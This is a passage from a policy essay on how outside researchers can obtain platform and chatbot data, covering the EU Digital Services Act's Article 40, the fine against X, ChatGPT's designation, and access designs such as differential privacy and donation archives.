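| Who can ask | Researchers free of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers, who must also belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| In use since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

Suppose a researcher suspects that Instagram recommends dieting videos to 14-year-olds who have lingered on one. She could collect the public videos under Article 40(12), but she would need access under Article 40(4) to find out which ones the app recommended to 14-year-olds.

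The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure for non-public data, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The researcher consults the platform's data catalogue, a public list of the kinds of data it holds. She can also ask for data that the catalogue omits.
2. She applies through an EU website, explaining which risk she is studying, why she needs the data and how she will protect it. She must disclose her funding and promise to publish her results free of charge.
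3. She can send the application to the regulator in her own country for a first assessment, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision.
4. Within 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, that regulator either sends the company a formal request or tells her why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
5. The request specifies the data and how she will receive it. For sensitive data, this may mean a secure research environment, where she can analyse the data but can't copy it out.
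6. The company supplies the data or asks the regulator to amend the request.

A company can seek an amendment if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests may justify stricter safeguards, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. The company can also ask for mediation, though the regulator doesn't have to accept the outcome.

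The regulator therefore takes over decisions that Facebook made alone in Social Science One, including who gets the data. But the regulator can't easily check whether a company has supplied all the data, so a dataset provided under Article 40 could have the same kind of gap that Giglietto found.

### X and the fight over public data

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which should have been easy to get. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning, using a copy of the decision that American politicians published. Marsh and Seiling both work for organisations that press for better access, but most of the details come from the Commission's own investigation.

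For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications for data and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Most of the other acceptance rates are blacked out in the published copy. Three employees worked on applications part-time. X often asked applicants for more information about one point, then rejected them on another. It also turned away researchers outside the EU, although the Act sets no such limit.

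X steered rejected applicants towards its paid service, which sold equivalent data to anyone for $5,000 a month or more. The Commission decided that such charges unlawfully restrict research, at least when researchers have no free alternative. It also decided that X couldn't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts with automated software).

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised faster decisions, free access and new terms that allow scraping, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. The Commission says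 it clarified several points in response.

If X keeps to the timetable, researchers will have waited more than three years for a service they became legally entitled to in 2023. X may also win the case it filed against the fine in February. The case continues despite the plan, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, made binding commitments on researchers' access in June 2025. That October, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

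### Nearly a year without non-public data

By 19 May 2026, researchers had filed 49 applications for non-public data, most of them concerning social media, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that nobody had yet obtained any data, though an official said regulators were getting closer after a difficult start.

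Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller explained that regulators send applications back for several rounds of questions before considering approval. An application filed on the first day would have waited more than ten months by mid-September, compared with a target of under four.

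AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, announced an application on that first day. It wanted to know how many people still visit other websites after Google's search engine gives them an AI-written summary, and how many stay on Google. Google would have these figures, and outsiders can only estimate them. No application had succeeded by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch can't have received the data this way before then.

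No approved request for non-public data had reached a company by September, so these delays don't show that companies refuse to hand it over. The difficulty so far has been getting requests through the regulators' checks. How Meta or Google will respond to a formal request is still unknown, although the history of access to public data gives little reason to expect a quick response.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has the largest share of the work on data access applications, since it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated as of spring 2025. That spring, it surveyed 116 researchers for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), and 89% expected to apply. The 103 who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. The number is large partly because researchers must apply separately for each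 platform.

The actual total after nearly seven months was 49 applications. The survey reached people through research networks, so it probably attracted the researchers keenest to apply, and it's easy to say you will apply before you have seen the form. Respondents also expected obstacles. Funding worried 58% of them, the application process 47% and the compliance requirements 45%, while 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying these companies.

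Only 27 of the 116 researchers had already used a company's own access scheme. Two of them got all the data they had asked for, 16 got part of it and nine got none. That is a tiny group, but even if requests succeeded much more often, many researchers would still have incomplete data and would have to work out whether the missing part changed their results.

Few of the respondents planned to study children. When asked about the main risk they would investigate, 42% chose elections, civic debate and public security, 8% chose public health and minors, and 3% chose physical or mental well-being. Regulators may therefore have little experience with applications for sensitive data about minors when they begin to receive many of them.

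Two research groups, NetLab UFRJ in Rio de Janeiro and the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy in Cambridge, scored 15 platforms on access to posts and advertising data in the EU, Britain and Brazil. They found that access was "uneven and frequently limited".

### What counts as "data"?

Even approved researchers could dispute what they have a right to receive. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that companies benefit from this. She examined the Act, the data catalogues, and comments on the draft rules by the companies behind 15 of the 25 services covered at the time.

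Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that companies shouldn't have to create data they don't already have. The final rules give a broad list of examples, including users' engagement histories, the results of experiments and records of changes to moderation systems. But most of the catalogues that Annabell studied favour numbers and existing datasets.

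A narrow definition of "data" would hurt some kinds of research more than others. Suppose a platform tested a feature that keeps teenagers scrolling at night. A table could show that the feature added 11 minutes a day, while an internal memo might show that staff had expected it to reduce teenagers' sleep and launched it anyway. A historian or sociologist would want the memo, and Annabell worries that such scholars will lose out if everyone treats "data" as a synonym for statistics.

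Meta's point is more reasonable than Amazon's. If a platform has never recorded whether users finish a video, a law on access to data shouldn't normally require it to start. But a company could then avoid awkward questions by not collecting the data needed to answer them. A regulator that wants to know about 13-year-olds may need separate powers to make companies collect that data.

### Britain's unfinished scheme

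Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to create one, and Ofcom set out three possible models that summer. In June 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce complained that the government had still not published a plan for implementing them.

The taskforce is a group of experts set up by Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme. It has no enforcement powers (Smart Data Research UK, *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce*). On 9 September, it published its conclusions that researchers still face significant barriers, including in the study of children's well-being, and that no single method of access will meet all their needs (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

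The taskforce recommends three methods, including scraping public posts and data donation. Clearer legal guidance would help universities that want to scrape posts but fear a lawsuit. That fear has some basis, since X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on the platform, although a judge dismissed the case the following year. Common standards for data donation would make it easier for teenagers to find and share a usable file.

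The third and most ambitious proposal is an independent intermediary between companies and researchers, created by law. It would approve researchers, manage the data and provide secure access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, argues that it could supply data that researchers cannot get through scraping or donation. It would take the longest to set up, because the government would first have to settle its funding, powers and technical design.

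Amy Orben, who co-chairs the taskforce and studies adolescent mental health, blames the lack of evidence about social media and mental health mainly on companies that don't share data. Better data would help, but even complete records wouldn't be enough to establish cause.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims that it harmed young users. The settlement, which still needed court approval at the time, includes default time limits for American teenagers and restrictions on late-night use. Boutopoulou mentions no provision for researchers, and asks who will be able to check independently whether the measures work. A bill in the US Senate, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would give researchers a legal way to get platforms' data, but Congress hasn't passed it.

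### The companies' case for refusing

Privacy is the companies' most serious objection. People who share something with friends haven't agreed to show it to a university, and they may be identifiable even with their names removed. Google makes a similar argument in a dispute over a different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to share search data with rivals. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that it must hand over private searches "without sufficient anonymization".

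PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that Google's proposed method of protecting users removed almost every rare search and left the data close to useless for rivals. The Commission instead ordered Google to share more detailed data, under contracts and audits. Google's concern was real, because rare searches are often the most identifying. But they can also matter most to researchers, since few people search for a particular method of self-harm.

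Researchers reply that secure environments, contracts and audits can protect people without removing detail from the data. They also point out, as Weller did, that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to paying customers. X, for example, charges $5,000 a month for access to public posts, which are no less sensitive when a customer pays for them. This inconsistency is a weak argument for sharing private messages, though, because X's paid service doesn't include them.

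Companies can cite Cambridge Analytica as a case of a university researcher misusing data, and the scandal led to a $5 billion fine for Facebook. The researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, collected the data through his own company, using a connection that Facebook offered to app developers in general, not a research scheme. Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator would have asked who was paying him, why he needed information about 87 million people and where he would keep it.

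Facebook told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data in 2015 and accepted its assurance that it had done so, but reporters found in 2018 that copies still existed. A company that gives researchers copies of its data would also find it hard to check that they had deleted them. This is a strong argument for having researchers work inside a secure environment, but a much weaker one for refusing them access altogether.

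Companies have also used the scandal against research that had little in common with it. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser tool that recorded the adverts they saw. Facebook said its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the shutdown. A Commission official called this inaccurate and said the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

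Meta has questioned whether researchers are competent to handle its data, and the Irish survey gives that doubt some support. Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure environment at their own institution, and 43% weren't very familiar with the GDPR. A shared national facility could provide a secure environment more cheaply than having dozens of universities each build their own. A platform could also run the environment itself, but it might then be able to see what researchers were asking about it.

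Security is a narrower objection. If a platform revealed exactly how it detects child abusers, some could use this to avoid detection. Article 40 lets a company raise this with the regulator, which can restrict how researchers see the material. Few studies of children's well-being would need details of detection methods anyway.

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify, though companies seldom publish figures. Staff have to find the data, document it, answer questions and check for missing users. A small company could struggle with this, which is a good reason to require data sharing only from services with tens of millions of users. Researchers have costs too. A university that spends a year on an application may have to pay someone's salary before it receives any data.

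## Could outside researchers study minors' chatbot logs?

European law will soon let researchers request ChatGPT data that OpenAI doesn't publish. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot with that status. Vetted researchers will be able to use the same Article 40 procedure that covers Instagram and TikTok. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these researchers can request data to study the risks ChatGPT creates and to check whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Those risks include negative effects on minors and on mental well-being.

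The right concerns risks within the EU, so it is unlikely to cover American teenagers' logs. A regulator will also weigh each request against OpenAI's confidentiality and trade secrets, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

### When the duties begin

News reports disagreed about OpenAI's deadline. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, put it at the end of November, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) put it at the end of December. The European Commission's notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so the end of November is a miscount.

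As of early December 2026, nobody can yet use Article 40 to get data about ChatGPT. If a researcher applies in the first week of January and the Irish regulator takes its full 80 working days, OpenAI will receive the request around the end of April. Earlier applications concerning other companies have taken much longer, and PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

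### Does the law cover ordinary chat?

The Commission put ChatGPT on its list because of its search function. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold, but that number includes only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. OpenAI said an earlier figure was "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025).

The designation refers simply to "ChatGPT", which the European Commission calls a "hybrid service" because it answers questions in several ways, including by searching the web. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the Commission could still apply the law to the search-like features alone or to the whole service.

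Earlier decisions support a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. When it designated WhatsApp, the rules applied only to public channels, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*.

The best argument for a broader reading is that the Act requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include ordinary chat. Researchers can request data about the risks OpenAI has to assess, so they could request data about chat if it counts as a related system. The Commission also says it can now investigate any related system, although it hasn't specified what that includes for ChatGPT.

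The difference matters for studies of minors. Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT about a chemical equation, and it searches the web. She then writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, and ChatGPT replies without searching. On the narrow reading, a researcher might get only the chemistry exchange. A whole dataset like this would contain many factual questions and few personal disclosures, so it would overstate how much teenagers use ChatGPT for homework.

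The distinction between search and chat also depends on OpenAI's software. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode because ChatGPT automatically determines when to look something up. A software update could therefore change whether the law covers thousands of conversations. An answer can also draw on anything the user said earlier in the conversation, so a researcher may not be able to interpret it without the earlier messages.

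These practical problems make the broad reading more sensible, but the Commission and perhaps the courts still have to decide. A team that wants to study emotional support should explicitly ask for ordinary chats and have another source of data ready. Even if the law covers those chats, the team would have to persuade the regulator that it needs to read them because totals couldn't answer its question.

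### What the public will be able to see

Unvetted researchers can use a different part of Article 40 to collect public data. On social media, that includes millions of posts, but for ChatGPT, Vermeulen and Lemoine describe public data as whatever is publicly accessible on the chatbot's interface. That won't include a teenager's conversations unless she has shared them publicly.

Advertising records may reveal more. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026, and the Act will require it to publish a searchable collection of them. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" describing conversations where their products might be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the company to publish the hints for each advert, because they would show whether a business can ask for its adverts to appear beside conversations about health symptoms or trouble with a friend. She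 expects OpenAI may resist. Publishing the hints would let anyone check how the company makes money from sensitive conversations without having to read them.

OpenAI must also write yearly risk assessments and pay for independent audits, though it chooses the auditor. The reports could give outsiders their first regular account of how ChatGPT affects European minors, but OpenAI and its auditor would decide how much detail to include.

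### Companion apps and built-in chatbots

When the Commission announced the designation, ChatGPT was the only AI chatbot on its list, so the strictest rules did not cover companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, which would be too few for designation even if all of them lived in the EU. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found no EU law written specifically for such apps.

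The threshold suits a market with a few very large services, but it fits companion apps poorly. *AI Companions* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, cites growth from 16 active apps in 2022 to at least 337 by July 2025. Fifty apps with a million European users each would together exceed the threshold, but none would come close to it alone.

Even with a lower threshold, regulators would still have to enforce the rules against companies with no European office. The Lab examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, whose owners are all outside the EU and Britain. European privacy law requires such companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but the Lab could find one only for Replika. The terms of four of the apps specify that the law of California, Maryland or Singapore applies.

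Researchers may find it easier to get data about chatbots built into social networks. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is part of the social network X. The Commission has said that the Act can cover an AI model built into a service it has already designated, and it opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026. A researcher studying teenagers could therefore request data about the chatbots in Instagram or Snapchat without waiting for January. However, Snapchat's chatbot appears among a user's private messages, so the company might argue that the designation doesn't cover it.

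### Regulators' compulsory orders

Regulators can demand information from companies that outside researchers can only request. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test for and limit their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency make such inquiries even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

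A company that has counted how often its chatbot misses suicidal messages would have to give the FTC that figure if the order covered it. Academics have no right to see the companies' replies, though, and the FTC can't publish trade secrets or confidential business information. The public may also wait years for a report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, a period in which a chatbot company would replace its models many times.

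In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from the services it regulates and fine those that refuse. Ofcom has said the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, which left out some private one-to-one chatbots. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. The Act's scope also matters to researchers, because Britain's unused power to create a data access scheme applies to services regulated under the Act.

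Under the Online Safety Act, a coroner investigating a child's death can also ask Ofcom to obtain records of what the child did on a regulated service, and Ofcom can order the company to preserve them. The coroner could then read months of conversations that the family can't open. But these records would cover only children who died, so they can't show how many other children had similar conversations and survived.

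No American law gives researchers access to chatbot logs. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act might not do so even if Congress passed it, since its 2023 version covered services where people mainly view other users' posts.

A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, the total number of times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the figures, which contain no personal information. They will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose chatbot misses half of its suicidal users will report fewer referrals than one whose chatbot detects them all. The state could improve the measure by also asking for the number of active users and an estimate of missed cases, with separate figures for minors.

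### Evidence in court

People who sue a chatbot company can demand relevant logs and internal documents through a process called discovery. Their expert witnesses may then read material that academics couldn't get by asking. Judges usually limit the use of confidential evidence to the case, so a psychologist who studies the logs for a bereaved family can't normally reuse them in a journal article.

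Some of the evidence becomes public when lawyers show it at trial or a judge unseals it. It can reveal what a company knew, but lawyers look for documents that help their clients, not for a representative sample.

OpenAI had to prepare 20 million de-identified conversations for the lawyers in *The New York Times*' copyright case, which weakens the argument that it can't assemble a large sample for outside researchers. That doesn't prove the sample was safe to share, and researchers would have much more reason than copyright lawyers to want to know what a particular 15-year-old was going through.

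### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

Companies can also support outside research voluntarily. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for independent studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, up to $1 million per project. It accepted applications from any country until 6 October and promised to notify successful applicants by 13 November.

A panel of OpenAI's experts and advisers chooses the projects. It considers whether a study can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies, and applicants must disclose any industry funding. But the panel also considers how well a study complements OpenAI's internal research, and it may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. Even an honest panel with these criteria could fund several studies of break reminders but none of whether ChatGPT weakens friendships.

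Grant holders must send OpenAI an update in the first three months of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. The update is due at most four and a half months after OpenAI told them they had won, and an ethics board may take much of that time to approve a study of minors. Few teams will have findings by then, but OpenAI will learn of any before the public does.

Every team must also send OpenAI a final report. The company "strongly" encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it. The call doesn't give OpenAI a veto over publication, but grant holders must accept further terms that the call doesn't include. The simplest way for OpenAI to strengthen the programme would be to list every funded project with its original plan and make a public report a condition of funding. Readers could then check whether a study with results awkward for OpenAI had gone unpublished.

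The greater limitation is that the call does not guarantee access to OpenAI's logs. Applicants must instead show that they can reach the people they want to study. A team that won $1 million, spent the maximum 10% on overheads, and needed $1,000 per teenager for recruitment, payment, clinical cover and analysis could study 900 teenagers. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of all ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, the team could expect one or two of its 900 teenagers to show such signs in a given week, compared with about 1,500 users in a random sample of a million accounts.

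The grants could still pay for good surveys, diary studies and trials of safeguards. They are much less suited to finding out how ChatGPT answers teenagers in rare but dangerous situations, which is where OpenAI's own records would help most.

### Four ways to give access

If a company opens its logs, by choice or because a law requires it, it could release files of de-identified conversations or let approved researchers work in a secure research environment. It could also run a query system that returns only totals, not conversations. Users could bypass the company by giving copies of their logs to an independent donation archive, where researchers could apply to use them.

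| Design | Privacy | Independence | Cost | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released files | Weak, because nobody can recall the copies | The company picks the contents but can't control the analysis | Low | How do chatbots word their replies? Does a classifier work? |
| Secure research environment | Good, if staff check everything that leaves | Good, if the company doesn't run it | High | How do conversations change over months? What comes before a dangerous reply? |
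| Queries that return totals | Very good, if the system adds noise | Limited, because the company usually supplies the classifier | Moderate to build, then low | How common is something? Did an update change it? |
| Independent donation archive | Depends on security and on what donors understand | High | High for each donor | Do chats affect sleep, mood or friendships? Which apps does one child use? |

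Released files are the easiest for researchers to use, but mistakes in releasing them are the hardest to correct. AOL took down its file of users' searches within days in 2006, but people had already copied it, and copies still circulate. A company could safely release simulated conversations, or perhaps adults' conversations if those adults had checked them and agreed to publication. It shouldn't release minors' real conversations, because a 13-year-old can't foresee who will be able to recognise her from them in ten years.

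Health research shows that researchers can study very sensitive records in a secure environment. OpenSAFELY, a British system, gives them a way to study family doctors' records for most people in England. Researchers write their programs using made-up records, and the system runs those programs on the real ones. Staff check the results before releasing them, and OpenSAFELY publishes the programs so that others can see what the researchers did.

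Conversations would be harder to handle than medical codes. An official can quickly see whether a table contains a group of only two people, but would have to read a quoted message closely to decide whether a classmate might recognise it. Made-up conversations may also lack real teenagers' slang, so a few approved people would have to read some real messages to check the classifier. The environment would need enough computing power to run a language model without sending text elsewhere.

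If OpenAI ran the research environment, it could see what researchers were investigating and prepare its response before they published. If a public body ran it on its own computers, it would need a second copy of the data, creating another target for theft. A reasonable compromise would keep the data on the company's computers but let an independent body control who enters, which programs they run and who can see the record of their work.

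### How noise protects a total

A query system could refuse to answer questions about small groups. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which matched conversation categories with users' jobs and education but reported results only for groups of at least 100 people. But a minimum size isn't enough by itself. Suppose a researcher asks how many 16-year-olds in a region mentioned self-harm, and the answer is 130. She then asks the same question but leaves out boys who play water polo and have Crohn's disease. If the answer is 129, and she knows there is only one such boy, she has learned that he mentioned self-harm, even though both totals were large.

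Differential privacy, which OpenAI already uses for its Signals statistics, prevents this by adding random error, or noise, to each answer. Its designers choose a privacy setting, written ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. With a common kind of noise, called Laplace noise, the typical error (the standard deviation) is:

typical error = √2 × the most that one user can change the total ÷ ε

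If the system counts each user at most once, one person can change the total by only 1. With ε = 0.1, the typical error is 1.41 × 1 ÷ 0.1, or about 14. The answers of 130 and 129 might come out as 121 and 140, so the questioner couldn't tell whether the boy had mentioned self-harm. Including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most 1.105 (e^0.1).

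The same noise can ruin a small count and leave a large one almost intact:

| True number of teenagers | Typical error | Error as a share of the true number | Range containing 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 118% | −18 to 42 |
| 1,200 | 14 | 1.2% | 1,170 to 1,230 |

When the true number is 12, about 15% of the noisy answers would be below zero, and a researcher couldn't tell whether a new self-harm challenge had a dozen participants or none. When the true number is 1,200, the noise is smaller than the variation expected by chance. If cases occur independently, chance alone would typically move the count by about 35 from one month to the next, and the noise raises that only to about 37.

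Counting messages instead of users makes the problem much worse. If one teenager can contribute up to 100 messages, the system must add 100 times as much noise to hide her, and the typical error rises to about 1,400, more than even the count of 1,200. The system should therefore count each person once or set a low limit on how many messages it includes from each person.

Dividing a large count into small groups brings the problem back. If the 1,200 cases came from all 27 EU countries and covered five different ages, splitting them by country and age would produce 135 groups averaging about nine cases each. A researcher could learn the EU total but very little about 13-year-olds in Portugal.

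Researchers also can't ask unlimited questions. If someone asked the same question 100 times and got fresh noise each time, the errors would largely cancel out, and the average answer would typically be wrong by only 1.4. The system therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on the sum of the ε values for all questions. A budget of 1 would allow ten questions with an ε of 0.1 each. Research teams would have to share those questions, and whoever allocated them would have a good deal of influence over what the public learned.

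The system could store each answer and repeat it when someone asks the same question. It could also publish a fixed set of rates every month, which would answer the most common questions without using up the privacy budget on duplicates. However, adding noise doesn't correct the classifier's errors. If the classifier misses half of the suicidal teenagers, the total will be about half the true figure at any privacy setting.

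### What an independent archive would add

A donation archive can include information that the company never had. A teenager could give it her conversations from ChatGPT and a companion app, answer questions about her sleep and friendships, and let researchers contact her again six months later. Such an archive is better for studying harm than a company's logs, although teenagers who donate will differ from those who don't.

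An archive could also collect conversations from the companion apps that Article 40 doesn't cover. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data from a company of any size, so a German teenager can ask Nomi for her conversations even though no vetted researcher can. Small companies may make this difficult. The AI Accountability Lab found that neither Linky nor Nomi clearly explained users' rights or how to use them. An archive could give donors standard request letters, record which companies reply, and report those that don't to privacy regulators.

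The organisation running the archive would need secure storage, staff to remove identifying details, a clinician on call and funding that lasts longer than one research grant. AI companies could contribute to a common fund, provided they had no say over who used the archive. The organisation should also contact donors when they turn 18 so that they can decide again whether to leave their conversations in the archive.

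No single design could answer all of a regulator's questions about a chatbot that discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Noisy totals could show how many European teenagers receive such replies. Researchers working in a secure environment could study what usually leads up to them. With an archive, researchers could follow some of the teenagers to find out whether they later stopped talking to their parents. If there were only enough money for two of these, an independent archive and the company's totals would be a good pair, because researchers could use each to find errors in the other.

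### Which lessons from social media apply?

Companies can end voluntary schemes at their own discretion. Meta closed CrowdTangle, and OpenAI could decide not to repeat its grants. Researchers may wait longer for data under a legal duty, but the duty is harder to withdraw, and fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The argument about what counts as "data" will probably return too. Researchers may need the instructions the company gave the model, the memories it stored about the user, and a record of which version wrote each reply. From the transcript alone, they could see that a chatbot told a boy to keep a secret, but not whether an update caused it. Researchers should name these records in their application, because the company may otherwise send only the text.

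Methods that depend on public posts mostly don't work for chatbot conversations. Researchers kept studying social media after companies restricted access because they could scrape posts, follow public accounts and compare what they found with official figures. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, and hardly anyone else sees it. Researchers can also study a popular dieting video without knowing who watched it, but a chatbot's dieting advice may respond to something a girl said about her own body. Even a file containing only the chatbot's replies could therefore reveal what she said.

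Consent is simpler for chatbot logs than for social media messages in one respect. A teenager who donates her Instagram messages also hands over messages her friends wrote, whereas in an ordinary chatbot log she is the only person who wrote anything. She may mention her friends, but researchers don't need the friends' own messages to understand hers.

The lesson from Facebook's dataset on shared links is the hardest to apply. The dataset's missing users came to light only because Facebook had published other figures. Few such figures exist for private chats, so researchers would have to create their own. They could ask 500 teenagers who had donated their ChatGPT logs for permission to check whether the same accounts appeared in the data that OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI said the data covered every teenage account and 100 of the 500 were missing, the researchers would know that something was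 wrong before they published any rates.
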